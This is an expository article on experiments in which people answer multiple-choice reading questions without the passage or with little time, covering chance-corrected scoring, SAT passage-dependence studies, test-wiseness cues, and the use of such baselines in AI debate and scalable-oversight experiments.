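# Human trials of guessing the right answer without doing the task

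## What a guessing trial is and how to read its score

A guessing trial is an experiment in which people choose among answer options without the means or the time to work out the answer properly. These trials usually use a multiple-choice reading test. The experimenter shows a question and its options, withholds the text the question is about (or shows it only briefly), and counts how often people pick the key, which is the option scored as correct. The other options, called distractors, are wrong answers written to look plausible. The chance rate is how often a person choosing at random would pick the key, which is 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two.

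Designers of reading tests can use such trials to check whether their questions require reading the passage, a property they call passage dependence. According to *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests*, the strongest check is to give people the same questions with and without the passage. If people do nearly as well without it, the test is measuring something other than reading. Researchers who study the supervision of AI systems have since used reading tests in their own experiments, where the same problem arises.

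### Oversight experiments and their wrong answers

In this literature, an overseer is a person who judges answers that they cannot fully check. To find out how well overseers do, an experimenter needs questions with known answers and a judge who lacks some information that the AI system has. Reading tests make both easy to arrange. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, and kept two options for each, the correct answer and the best distractor. Two language models with access to the text each argued for one option, and a judge without access chose between the options. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time.

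How impressive 88% is depends on how often people choose correctly when they see only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues measured that too, and got 60%. So the arguments raised accuracy by about 28 points, whereas a comparison with the 50% expected from random guessing would have suggested 38. If the wrong answers had been easier to spot and people had scored 85% without the arguments, the same 88% would have been almost no evidence that the arguments helped.

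Other experimenters take the same precaution in different ways. In one condition of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), AI judges are given only the question and two answers in random order, and are asked to pick the more likely one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the same people answer before and after reading a debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The first figure is needed to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already believed.

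Subtracting a baseline doesn't fully solve the problem, though. In these experiments, the distractor stands in for an AI system's mistake or lie. If distractors have telltale signs that an AI's own false answers would lack, the judge gets help that a real overseer would not have, and the arguments may draw the judge's attention to those signs.

The judge can also be too good for the trial. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer each QuALITY question, with all four options shown. Four participants averaged 48.6% alone and 76.8% with help from an AI assistant, which scored 59.2% when asked directly. A fifth participant scored 89% alone. The design required people who lacked something the model could provide, and this participant apparently didn't, so Bowman and colleagues excluded them from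 the results. They suspected the person was a talented speed-reader, could not fully rule out cheating, and acknowledged that the exclusion introduced a selection effect.

### What the experimenter can withhold

In a no-source trial the experimenter withholds the text entirely, while in a timed trial people get the text for only seconds or a few minutes. Correct answers in a no-source trial cannot come from reading the text during the trial, but in a timed trial they may come from someone who searched for the right word and read the right paragraph. QuALITY used a timed trial for this reason, to find questions that people could not answer by skimming.

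The experimenter can also withhold the question to test how much the options alone give away. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), language models that saw only the options significantly beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer, in 11 of 12 cases. A model might do this by noticing how the options are worded, by inferring the likely question from them, or by having seen the test during training, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

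### Where the extra points come from

Guessers can sometimes beat chance because of faults in the wrong answers. The clearest such fault is an artifact, a feature of the options that comes from how they were written and gives away the right answer to someone who hasn't done the task. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short description, had the highest options-only accuracy in *Artifacts or Abduction*, 58.5%. It was also the paper's only dataset in which people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones. Any difference between the human prose and the model's prose therefore also separates right answers from wrong ones, and a guesser who notices it doesn't need to understand the scene.

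A distractor can also fail because the question rules it out. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) gives the example of a question that asks for the name of Mina's sister, with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Readers can eliminate David without the story, even though nothing about the option's wording is odd.

A guesser can sometimes infer the right answer from the question even when the distractors are well written. Suppose a question asks why a captain regrets leaving the station. The guesser now knows that the captain left, that it went badly, and roughly what sort of story this is, and one of the four reasons offered may fit that story better than the others. General knowledge can also help. If the passage reports a fact about the real world, some people will already know it and will recognise the right answer whatever the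 distractors are.

Other questions about the same passage can also give clues to the answer. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they had answered without the passages. Students most often cited choosing answers consistent with the other questions and working out the missing passage's theme from the whole set. This is respectable reasoning, and arguably close to what a reading test is meant to measure. An experimenter can prevent it by showing each person only one question per text, as Khan and colleagues did with their human judges.

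Timed trials add partial reading to the list. Memory of the source also belongs on it. A person may have read the story years ago, or the story may have been in a language model's training data. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) raised this problem about an earlier dataset built on books and film scripts, since famous works are widely discussed in the text that models are trained on. Khan and colleagues cited the same concern as a reason for testing AI judges on the question and answers alone.

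So a high score in a no-source trial does not by itself prove that the distractors are badly written. Rewriting them would fix the case of David and HellaSwag's mismatched authorship, but it would not stop a guesser who knows the fact or remembers the story. To prevent that, the experimenter has to change the text or the participants. All these routes to the right answer matter in an oversight experiment, because each lets the judge succeed without the help under study, but a single accuracy figure does not distinguish them.

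### Correcting for chance

A raw accuracy of 55% means one thing with four options and quite another with two. The standard adjustment is the chance-corrected score,

(p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is accuracy and c is the chance rate. It comes from a simple picture of the guesser. Suppose someone knows a share k of the answers and picks blindly on the rest. Their expected accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the formula. Blind choice scores 0 on average and perfect accuracy scores 1.

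In an invented trial with 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 55 right. The score is (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.40. If the guesser either knows an answer or picks at random, this means they knew 40 answers and got 15 of the other 60 right by luck. In a second invented trial, with 100 two-option questions, a guesser gets 70 right. The score is again 0.40, from (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50). On the same assumption, this guesser also knew 40 answers but got 30 of the other 60 right by luck.

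Examiners have long used the same correction in another form. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, writes it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. If nobody skips a question, dividing this by the number of questions gives the chance-corrected score. Frary considers "correction for guessing" a bad misnomer, because the result does not estimate what people would have scored if they had been unable to guess.

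The corrected score measures the share of answers a person knows only if they either know the answer to a question or know nothing about it. *An Analysis on the Corrective Formula for Multiple Choice Questions* points out that people usually have partial knowledge, which lets them rule out an option or two. Someone who can rule out one of the four options on every question and picks blindly among the other three will get about 33% right. Their corrected score will be (0.333 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.11, even though they don't know any of the answers. If they can rule out two options each time, they still don't know any answers, but their accuracy rises to 50% and their corrected score to 0.33.

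This also means that corrected scores from four-option and two-option trials can't be compared, though the formula seems to allow it. Suppose the experimenter takes the same questions and keeps only the key and one distractor. With no change in the guesser's knowledge, the corrected score falls from 0.11 to 0 if the remaining distractor is always one they could not rule out, and rises to 1 if it is always the one they could. An experimenter who keeps the best distractor is hoping for something close to the first case, but cannot predict from a four-option result how far the score will fall.

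Corrected scores can also fall below zero. The judges in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues chose between two statements, so their starting accuracy of 41.3% corrects to −0.17, which can't be read as the share of answers they knew. A negative score can come from sampling noise or from false beliefs that make a wrong option more attractive than the right one, a case Frary calls misinformation. The correction also magnifies sampling noise. On 100 two-option questions, a blind guesser will usually score between 40% and 60%, which corrects to between −0.20 and 0.20.

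### Single questions and averages

To learn which questions are guessable, and not just how guessable the whole test is, an experimenter needs several people to guess on each question. One right answer to a four-option question is weak evidence, since a blind guess succeeds one time in four. Even with five people guessing blindly, a majority will be right on about 10% of four-option questions and half of two-option questions. A unanimous right answer is stronger evidence, since five blind guessers will all be right on only one in 1,024 four-option questions, though on one in 32 two-option questions. Having several people also reduces the effect of one unusual guesser, such as the participant who scored 89% under Bowman and colleagues' time limit.

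The overall average can't replace this, because it can hide questions that are easy to guess. If five of 100 four-option questions are obvious to everyone and people can only guess at random on the other 95, the expected average is 28.75%, only slightly above the 25% expected from chance. Cheng and Gao (2002), in *Passage Dependence in Standardized Reading Comprehension*, found a similar pattern when they gave university students questions from China's College English Test without the passages. Two groups averaged 39.91% and 28.89%, but the share of right answers on some items reached 94% and 88%.

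Liusie and colleagues deliberately looked for this spread by training a model to answer without the passages and sorting questions by its "effective number of options". This measure of uncertainty is 4 when the model spreads its probability evenly over four options and 1 when it puts all its probability on one. Three graduate students, also working without the passages, got 92% right on the 100 questions with the lowest effective number of options and 32% on the 100 with the highest.

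Tempting wrong answers can hide guessable questions in an average score. On a test of 100 four-option questions, if everyone gets ten right, chooses a tempting wrong answer on thirty, and guesses blindly on the other sixty, the expected average is exactly 25%, the same as chance.

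## College admission reading tests taken without the passages

The SAT is a standardised test that American universities use in admissions. For decades its verbal part included prose passages, each followed by several multiple-choice questions. The questions had five options at the time of the trials below, so the chance rate was 20%. The College Board owns the test, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed it and published much of the research on it.

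In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave 197 college students SAT reading questions without the passages. The students, split between two experiments, scored well above chance.

Students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard to guess tended to be hard under normal conditions too. Katz and colleagues measured this normal difficulty using a measure based on "equated delta", which rises as fewer people answer a question correctly and adjusts for differences between the groups who took different editions of the test. They concluded that SAT reading scores depend substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

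### Does guessing show that readers ignore the passage?

A trial without the passages shows how well people can do with nothing to read, but not how people taking the real test reach their answers. If 45% of people answer a question correctly without the passage, and 75% of similar people answer it correctly with the passage, then the passage accounts for the extra 30 points. We can use the 45% to estimate how many of the readers could have answered correctly without reading, but not how many of them did.

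The correlations don't show how much reading the passages helps, either. If three students scored 30%, 40% and 50% without the passages and 60%, 70% and 80% with them, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, even though every student gained 30 points by reading. Likewise, if the passages made every question easier by the same amount, the questions' difficulty with and without the passages would correlate perfectly.

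A stronger version of the argument is that universities use the SAT to compare applicants, so if guessing ranks them in the same order as reading does, the passages add little to the comparison, even if everyone reads them carefully. How serious this problem is depends on the strength and cause of the correlation between guessing scores and verbal SAT scores. A large vocabulary helps students understand the answer options when guessing and the passage when reading. It also helped directly on the verbal SAT of the time, which included antonyms and analogies as well as reading questions. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect vocabulary, and the students who guessed well may also have been the best readers.

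### The defence from question difficulty

In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994), Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin, writing for ETS, instead studied people who had the passages. ("Construct-valid" means that a test measures the ability it claims to measure.) If those people were ignoring the passages, the properties of a passage should not affect which questions they got wrong.

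In *The Prediction of SAT Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages* (1991), Freedle and Kostin had already tried to predict the difficulty of SAT reading questions. For the 1994 defence, they took questions from the SAT and other admission tests and examined 65 features that might predict difficulty, 46 describing the passages and 19 describing the questions. They used stepwise regression, which adds features one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction. Passage features contributed substantially, sometimes explaining more than half of the variation in difficulty, while question features explained little. Freedle and Kostin concluded that Katz and colleagues had exaggerated the role of factors outside the passage.

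They later applied the same reasoning to listening. In *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?* (1999), they analysed 337 questions about 69 short recorded talks from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The features they examined included how abstract a talk was, how its argument was organised, how many negatives an answer option contained, and where in the talk the relevant information came. Features reflecting the talk's content and structure accounted for at least 33% of the variation in difficulty, and features of the questions alone again accounted for very little.

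This is decent evidence against the claim that test-takers pay no attention to the text. But that claim is extreme, and Freedle and Kostin's lowest "level" of validity is correspondingly easy to meet, since it requires only that text features have some significant effect on difficulty. A higher level requires text features to matter more than question features. A test could meet both requirements even if, as Katz and colleagues had said, other factors contribute substantially.

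The inference also has a gap, because passages shape the questions people write about them. An abstract passage about aesthetics will probably get abstract questions and answer options, which may be hard for someone who has never seen the passage. The abstractness of the passage would then predict difficulty even among guessers. A more direct test would run the same regression on scores from people without the passages. If passage features predicted those scores equally well, the original regression would be poor evidence of reading.

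Katz and Lautenschlager replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995). They stressed the high correlation they had found between performance with and without the passages. They described their conclusion as being about factors with "little to do with passage comprehension", which is milder than the "nothing" in the 1990 paper. They also described the question features as "assumed to measure non-passage factors".

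That assumption matters because a guesser relies on whether an answer is plausible, fits the rest of the question, and agrees with what they know about the world. Counts of words and negatives don't measure any of this. If the 19 question features miss most of what guessers use, their small contribution is weak evidence of how much guessing contributes to scores. The regression also had 46 passage features to choose from and only 19 question features, so it had more chances to find a passage feature that fitted by luck.

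The two sides were partly measuring different things. Freedle and Kostin asked what makes one question harder than another for people who can read the passage, and Katz and colleagues asked whether people could answer the questions without it. Passages can strongly affect how hard questions are even if many questions can still be guessed without them. The regressions make it likely that test-takers use the passages, but they don't measure what share of a student's right answers required reading.

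### How students said they guessed

Powers and Wilson, also at ETS, wanted to know what guessers were doing. They gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools reading questions similar to those planned for the revised SAT of 1994, but without the passages. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reported that there were 350 students, all in their second-to-last year, and that they were compared with 10,000 students who had taken the new test with its passages in trials in 1990 and 1991. The guessers beat chance but did worse than the students with passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions.

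A gap of at most 21 points is small if the answers are supposed to depend mainly on the passages. But the two groups may have differed in verbal ability. Powers and Wilson chose verbally able students, who would probably have scored higher than an ordinary group if they had been given the passages. If the 10,000 were closer to ordinary, the comparison understates how much the passages helped. Giving each student some questions with passages and some without would have avoided this problem.

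After the test, the students filled in a questionnaire about their strategies. The two they reported most often were choosing options consistent with the other questions and reconstructing the theme of the missing passage. Both depend on having several questions about one text. Powers and Wilson-Leung (1995) reported in the journal version of the study, *Answering the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions without the Passages*, that these strategies were also more likely to lead to a right answer than the many others they asked about, most of which had less to do with reading.

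In an invented example, a question asks for the author's attitude to a canal company, and the options are admiring, puzzled, critical, nostalgic and indifferent. A guesser who sees only this question has little evidence for any option. The next two questions ask why the author mentions the dry wells and why the farmers' petition failed. These details make "critical" look like the best guess. That answer helps with the question about the wells, since an author who dislikes the company probably mentions them to show the harm it did.

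Better distractors would not remove the extra information, because it is in the questions, which have to mention things in the passage to ask about them.

The questionnaire results call for some caution because the students described their strategies afterwards, and people often can't say accurately how they reached an answer. The link between strategy and success could also run the other way, because students can only look for consistency where the other questions offer some, and those may be the easier questions to guess. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it doesn't seem to come from one subgroup. *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task* (Powers, 1995) reanalysed the data and found that young men and women performed similarly and reported much the same use of reasoning, personal knowledge and guessing, with a few small and often inconsistent differences.

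Viadero reported that half of the students interviewed thought skipping the passages might help when time was short, but most recommended reading them.

### More questions, better guesses

If guessers combine clues across questions, they should do better when they see more questions about the same passage. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found this when they reanalyzed earlier studies together with new data. With more questions per passage, people guessed a higher percentage correctly, and a question's score without the passage correlated more strongly with its score with the passage.

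Freedle and Kostin attributed both results to a search for thematic coherence. On this view, test takers try to work out what the material is about and how its parts fit together, whether they have the passage or only the questions. The two sets of scores then correlate because the same skill produces both. This would answer the objection that guessing has nothing to do with reading. Freedle and Kostin concluded that the SAT reading test was "probably" consistent with a valid one.

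The correlation could also have risen simply because guessers had more clues. When people barely beat chance, the differences between questions in how many guessers choose the right answer are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with anything. With more clues, real differences between questions start to show, so the correlation can rise even if guessers and readers think quite differently. The rise in accuracy is the more useful finding because it shows that other questions supply usable information, however people process it.

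Even if the coherence account is right, it only helps test-makers who are content to measure reasoning about texts in general, not anyone who wants to know whether a person understood a particular passage or needed it to answer the questions.

### How many SAT questions were flawed?

*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999) reports a trial with the revised SAT, known for a time as the SAT-I. Examinees answered the reading questions from two parallel forms with and without the passages. Without the passages, examinees again scored much better than chance, and their overall scores correlated strongly with SAT verbal scores. An analysis of individual questions classed more than 60% as flawed.

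"Flawed" here means that people can answer a question correctly without the passage, as on the old SAT, not that its wording contains a mistake. The percentage of flawed questions therefore depends heavily on how far above chance the results on a question must be before it counts. Suppose 100 people guess on a five-option question and 30 choose the correct answer. Blind guessing would produce a result that high only about 1% of the time, so the question is guessable in the statistical sense. Yet 70 of the 100 people got it wrong, and the chance-corrected score is only 0.125. A test made up entirely of such questions could still be very hard to pass without reading the passages.

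So the 60% should not be read as the share of questions that a typical person can answer without the passage. The 1999 study also concludes that performance is *primarily* associated with factors unrelated to reading the passage. This conclusion has the same problem as the 1990 one, because correlations can be high even when reading the passage improves scores a lot.

### A children's test where guessing predicted readers' scores

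The best evidence that guessable questions affect people who do have the passage comes from a different test, the Gray Oral Reading Test, which clinicians use to identify reading problems. A child reads a short passage aloud, and the examiner then reads out questions about it. The editions at issue used multiple-choice questions.

Keenan and Betjemann tried the questions without the passages in 2006. *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess* (Keenan, Betjemann and Olson, 2008) recounts that people could answer most of them with above-chance accuracy. A later account gives the number as 56 of 65, or 86%, with accuracy above 75% on about 16 questions. The 86% is the share of questions answered above chance, not the guessers' accuracy, which was presumably much lower.

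Keenan and Betjemann also looked at people who had read the passages. How easily a question could be answered without reading was the best predictor of their performance, better than how accurately they had read the passage aloud. This goes further than the SAT correlations because it compares guessability with a measure of reading. It doesn't prove that readers ignored the text, since a question that common sense can answer is likely to be easy for readers too.

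They also found that children with reading disorders did as well as other children on the questions that people could guess without the passage, but worse on the questions that needed it. If the guessable questions tested reading, these children should have done worse on them too. Part of the effect could be that guessable questions are easy for everyone, which leaves little room for a difference. Either way, a child can have serious trouble reading and still score well enough to reassure a clinician.

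In their broader 2008 study, Keenan and colleagues tested whether different reading comprehension tests measure the same skills, and whether that changes as children develop. They gave the Gray test and several others to 510 people aged 8 to 18, and measured how much of the variation in comprehension scores came from decoding (recognising and sounding out written words) after accounting for listening comprehension. Decoding explained a further 7.5% of the variation on the Gray test, against 34% on a test where children match a sentence to a picture and 32% on one where they supply a missing word. They attribute the Gray test's low figure to its questions being guessable and to the examiner reading them aloud.

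That explanation is plausible, but the low figure is weak support for it. Decoding added even less, 3.3%, on the short-answer questions of the Qualitative Reading Inventory, where children have no options to choose from. Keenan and colleagues attribute this to the test's long passages, which let children work out difficult words from context. Since a small contribution from decoding can evidently have more than one cause, the experiment without passages is stronger evidence for the explanation.

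The Gray test has since dropped its multiple-choice questions. The test company PAR states that the open-ended format of the fifth edition "ensures" that the questions depend on the passage. Removing the options takes away any clues they contain and makes lucky guesses much rarer, but it can't by itself stop a child from answering from general knowledge. The studies of the new questions that PAR mentions therefore matter more than the format.

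### What a lone judge lacks

Freedle and Kostin found that guessing improved as the number of questions grew, so the SAT results probably overstate how well people guess when they see one question per text. Students could use one question to work out what another was about, and had about five from which to guess the passage's theme, whereas a judge in an oversight experiment who sees one question and two answers has only the facts in that question.

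The students had other advantages. College students and applicants have usually practised on similar tests and know what sort of answer the SAT rewards, and Powers and Wilson picked students who were good with words. Some judges in oversight experiments will be just as able, but they are unlikely to have practised for years on the dataset used.

The lone judge still has general knowledge and a sense of which answer fits the question, and may also benefit from clues in the wording of the options. The SAT trials can't show how much each one helps, because students had them all at once, along with the other questions about the passage. To predict a lone judge's accuracy from the SAT trials, an experimenter would need to rerun them with one question per passage and two options per question.

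## Tests in which only a flaw in the wording gives the answer away

SAT guessers had other help besides the wording. To test the effect of wording alone, an experimenter can ask about something nobody could know, such as why the fictional Duke of Orvany dismissed his council in 1412, and plant a flaw in the options. If people then choose the answer marked correct more often than chance, the flaw is the likely reason.

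Educational researchers call the skill of exploiting such flaws test-wiseness. The standard definition, from Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965), is the capacity to use the characteristics and format of a test, or of the testing situation, to get a high score. *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (Yang, 2000) reprints their taxonomy of test-wise strategies, reviews later experiments, and reports a large new one.

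The taxonomy separates strategies that work whoever wrote the test, such as managing time, guessing when the scoring rewards it, and eliminating options by logic, from strategies that depend on the writer's habits. A writer may make the correct answer longer than the wrong ones, qualify it more carefully, or put it in the middle. Millman and colleagues listed several of these habits together with their opposites ("longer (shorter)"), because another writer may have the opposite habit. A guesser who relies on such a habit therefore needs some idea of which version the writer has.

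Gibb had built the first full test of the skill a year earlier. It had 70 history questions on unfamiliar subjects, ten for each of seven flaws. Five of the flaws let a guesser use the correct answer's length, its precision, a word it shared with the question, absolute words, or grammar. The other two were absurd options and answers given away by another question. Later researchers borrowed Gibb's questions and wrote others like them.

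Yang gave 26 such questions, with four options each, to 390 students taking a three-month advanced course at a TOEFL preparation school in Shanghai. Yang suspected that such courses raise scores more by improving students' test-taking skills than by improving their English. Nearly all the students had practised on TOEFL papers, and the instructions encouraged them to use test-taking skills, so they probably scored higher than people who aren't looking for flaws would.

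### Flaws in a single option

The best-known cue is length. In an invented example, test-takers must say why the guild of Tessmark closed its gates, and the options are "fear", "a feud", "debt" and "because its members had lost the right to trade outside the town in winter". The last option stands out because it is much longer than the others. According to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, writers often lengthen the correct answer to make it indisputable. They have no such reason to add qualifications to a wrong answer.

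*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) included length among six cues in two 24-question tests. The 39 entering medical students who took them averaged 64.1% and 65.7%, but those averages combine all six cues. Real examinations give a better idea of the effect of length alone. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, questions whose correct answer was the longest option had an average score of 66.2%, against 61.9% for questions without that flaw. The difference is small, and the two sets may have differed in other ways. Many of the students also wouldn't have needed the cue, because they had studied the subject.

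Absolute words such as "always" and "never" should help a guesser because a single exception makes the statement false. If the options say that Merrow bees always die in winter, never leave the hive, eat only clover, or often nest near water, the last is the safest guess. People use this cue badly. Yang's students got 29.3% right on three questions of this kind, where blind guessing would give 25%. On one question, all three wrong options contained an absolute word, and 47.9% of the students chose the same wrong option while 13.6% chose the correct one.

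Earlier studies had also found that students in Taiwan tended to pick options with absolute words. Language or schooling might explain this, but Yang reports that Harmon, Morse and Morse (1994) found scores close to chance among 173 undergraduates in educational psychology and speech pathology courses. Test takers seem to know the rule much less well than people who write advice about tests.

A grammatical mismatch is easier to notice. Suppose a question begins "The masons of Orvany refused to" and the options are "the slate quarry", "pay the toll", "higher wages" and "a feast day". Only "pay the toll" completes the sentence grammatically. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* explains that question writers pay more attention to the correct answer than to the wrong options, so mismatches tend to occur in the wrong options.

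The evidence on this cue mostly concerns differences between people. According to Yang, Allan (1992) tested 51 first-year college students in Hong Kong on four cues. The grammar questions had the highest internal consistency, 0.71 out of a maximum of 1, meaning that students who got one right tended to get the others right. Questions with near-synonyms among the options had a consistency of only 0.19. So some students could reliably use grammar and others couldn't, although these figures don't show how large each group was.

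The correct answer may also repeat a word from the question. If a question asks what the Tessmark lantern law regulated, and the options are grain prices, street lanterns, burials and fishing, most guessers will choose street lanterns. Yang's students averaged 44.6% on five such questions, where chance was again 25%. About 41% of the students got at least three right, compared with about 10% expected from blind guessing.

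Harmon and colleagues, however, found scores close to chance on shared words as well. Yang's students may have done better because of their course or the instructions, or because the repeated words were more obvious. A shared root inside a longer word is harder to see than a repeated word, and spotting it takes some knowledge of the language. Individuals also differed a lot. In interviews about ten days later, 14 of 23 students who had scored high on Yang's test answered one shared-word question correctly, against 4 of 17 who had scored low. Yang had chosen the two groups by their scores on the same test, though, so some gap was to be expected.

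### Flaws that appear only when options are compared

If two options are opposites, a guesser may suspect that one of them is correct. A question might ask whether river tolls in Orvany rose, fell, went to the church, or applied only to salt after a reform. If the correct answer is "rose", the question writer can add "fell" without much thought. NCCPA's *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout from the American body that certifies physician assistants, warns that such a pair leaves the examinee with a 50/50 choice. It suggests adding a second pair of opposites, or using a pair that doesn't include the correct answer.

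Sometimes a test-taker can rule out options by logic alone. *A practical discussion* gives a medical question whose options include low, high and normal blood sugar. Every patient has one of the three, so if the question has only one correct answer, any option outside these three must be wrong.

Yang gave a point for choosing either of the two opposites, because the cue can't show which one is right. This makes the chance rate 50%, and the students averaged 52.1%, so they made almost no use of the cue. Yang instead compared their scores with a 25% chance rate and concluded that about 70% of the students could recognise and use opposites. 70% of them got at least three of the six questions right, but about 66% of people choosing blindly would have done the same.

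The students did better at rejecting near-synonyms. If two options say the same thing in different words, such as "the duke was poor" and "the duke lacked money", they can't both be the only correct answer, so a guesser can drop both. Yang again accepted either of the two remaining options. The students averaged 66.8%, against the same chance rate of 50%, and 87.7% of them got at least three of six right.

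The convergence strategy uses the whole set of options. The guesser picks the option that shares the most features with the others. Consider these four, with the question withheld:

- copper coins from Rome
- silver coins from Rome
- copper coins from Carthage
- copper rings from Rome

Each option has a metal, an object and a place. The correct answer, "copper coins from Rome", shares its metal with two other options, its object with two and its place with two, for a total of six matches. Each of the others has four. The correct answer has the most matches because people write distractors by changing one part of it at a time.

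According to Yang, Smith (1982) showed adults only the options and asked them to pick the correct answer, which they did more often than chance would predict. *Convergence principles* (White and Zammarelli, 1981) proposed three formal rules for deducing the answer from the options alone, applied them to two intelligence tests, and reported an experiment that supported the idea.

Convergence is awkward for test-makers because careful work can produce it. A distractor has to resemble the key to be plausible, but the key is easier to find when each distractor resembles it in a different way. Replacing a silly distractor with a plausible one could therefore remove one cue and strengthen convergence.

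The strategy also fails on some real questions. *Multiple-Choice Answers* reprints options from Ohio's high school graduation test. In one set, the options are 7000 kg, 0.0007 kg, 0.007 kg and 2 kg. Three contain a 7, which makes 2 kg look wrong, and the correct answer, 0.007 kg, is one decimal place away from another option. But another question asks which document first outlawed slavery, and the options are the Northwest Ordinance, the Declaration of Independence, the US Constitution and the Bill of Rights. The correct answer is the Northwest Ordinance, arguably the odd one out.

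### What training adds

Gibb tested the effect of training on 193 college students. The 101 who were taught the cues scored significantly higher on the 70 questions than the 92 who were not. With groups of this size, a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation would be significant, so the result alone doesn't imply a large gain. The internal consistency of the scores was 0.90 in the trained group and 0.72 in the untrained one, perhaps because some trained students readily adopted the cues and used them throughout, while others benefited little.

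In an experiment with 252 students and 24 questions in German, Thoma and Köller (2018), in *Test-wiseness*, varied whether students had training and whether they knew the topic. They confirmed that training helps, and found that knowledge also raised scores. This agrees with Rogers and Bateson (1991), who concluded from a study of 936 Canadian students in their last year of school that people gain most from cues when they also know something about the subject. For example, a student who knows that one option is false and notices that two others mean the same thing has only one of the four options left. Even with unfamiliar content, a guesser needs enough vocabulary to tell that two options are opposites.

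These comparisons combine several cues, so they can't show how much training improves the use of each one. In Smith's more specific study of convergence, high school students who learned the strategy outscored students who learned other test-taking skills on part of the verbal SAT. This is stronger evidence than a gain on questions with planted flaws, because nobody wrote the SAT questions to reward convergence.

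People also get better at using these cues without taking a course. In *Grade Level, Sex, and Selected Aspects of Test-Wiseness*, Hampton, Koehler and Slakter (1970) tested students in grades 5 to 11 on four cues (shared words, absurd options, near-synonyms and absolute words) and found that scores rose with grade. In *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness*, Crehan, Slakter and Koehler (1974) tested 539 students twice, two years apart, and found that scores increased significantly in four of five comparisons. In *Test-Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, Carter (1986) concluded from seventh-graders' comments on a deliberately faulty test that the students were quite proficient at using its clues. Their teachers seemed unaware that their own tests contained such clues.

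An adult judge in an oversight experiment therefore probably has some training, even if nobody has ever taught them a rule about test options.

### When only two options remain

Convergence works only when a question has at least three options. If the only options are the key and one distractor, such as "copper coins from Rome" and "silver coins from Rome", each has the same number of matches with the other, so counting matches can't identify the key.

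The same is true of using opposites to narrow the choice. If "rose" and "fell" are the only options left, knowing that the answer is probably one of them doesn't help. If the experimenter removes "fell" and keeps "went to the church", the guesser no longer sees a pair. Near-synonyms also stop helping, because a guesser who sees only one has no reason to reject it.

Length can still give the answer away after a question is cut from four options to two. A correct answer that was the longest of the four is still longer than the remaining distractor. Cutting options can also create this cue, because a correct answer that was second-longest becomes the longer of the two unless the experimenter keeps the longest distractor.

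When an experimenter cuts a four-option question to two options, an absolute word or a grammatical error remains a cue only if it is in the remaining distractor. It can then identify the answer, whereas with four options it might have ruled out just one of three distractors. A word shared by the question and the correct answer remains a cue if the remaining distractor lacks it. NCCPA advises writers to put a repeated word in more than one option. This works with four options, but the cue returns if the experimenter drops the other option containing the word.

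### From planted flaws to real distractors

In these experiments, the researchers choose how often each flaw appears and make it point to the correct answer. If people score 45% on questions where a word was planted in both the question and the correct answer, they can use shared words to some extent. How much this helps them on an ordinary test depends on how often only the correct answer shares words with the question.

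Rogers and Bateson classed 43% to 80% of the four-option questions in six Canadian school-leaving examinations as susceptible to test-wiseness. Yang put the share at 48% to 64% across the listening and reading sections of a TOEFL paper. But a question can count as susceptible without being oddly worded. Yang tried to answer the TOEFL questions without the recordings or passages, by eliminating options and guessing, and provisionally marked as susceptible the ones answered correctly. A second judge did the same, and Yang then checked the questions they agreed on against the students' answers. This method can pick out questions that general knowledge makes easy, and it may also have included a few that were answered correctly by luck.

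Counting a single cue gives a much lower estimate. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* examined 839 questions from Spanish examinations for entry to health specialties. Always choosing the longest option gave the correct answer 34.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so length was a real but limited cue.

The study also fitted a statistical model that predicted the correct option from several surface features at once. Options with absolute words were less likely to be correct, which matches the usual advice. Options that shared words with the question were also slightly less likely to be correct, whereas in Gibb's and Yang's tests they were more likely to be. A student who had learned from planted flaws to look for repeated words would have done worse by following that rule on these examinations.

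## The QuALITY speed validation, with 45 seconds to search a long text

Unlike the SAT guessers, who had no passage, people in the QuALITY trial had the whole text, but only enough time to skim it. Pang and colleagues used this timed trial, which they called speed validation, while building QuALITY to find questions that skimming and keyword search wouldn't solve.

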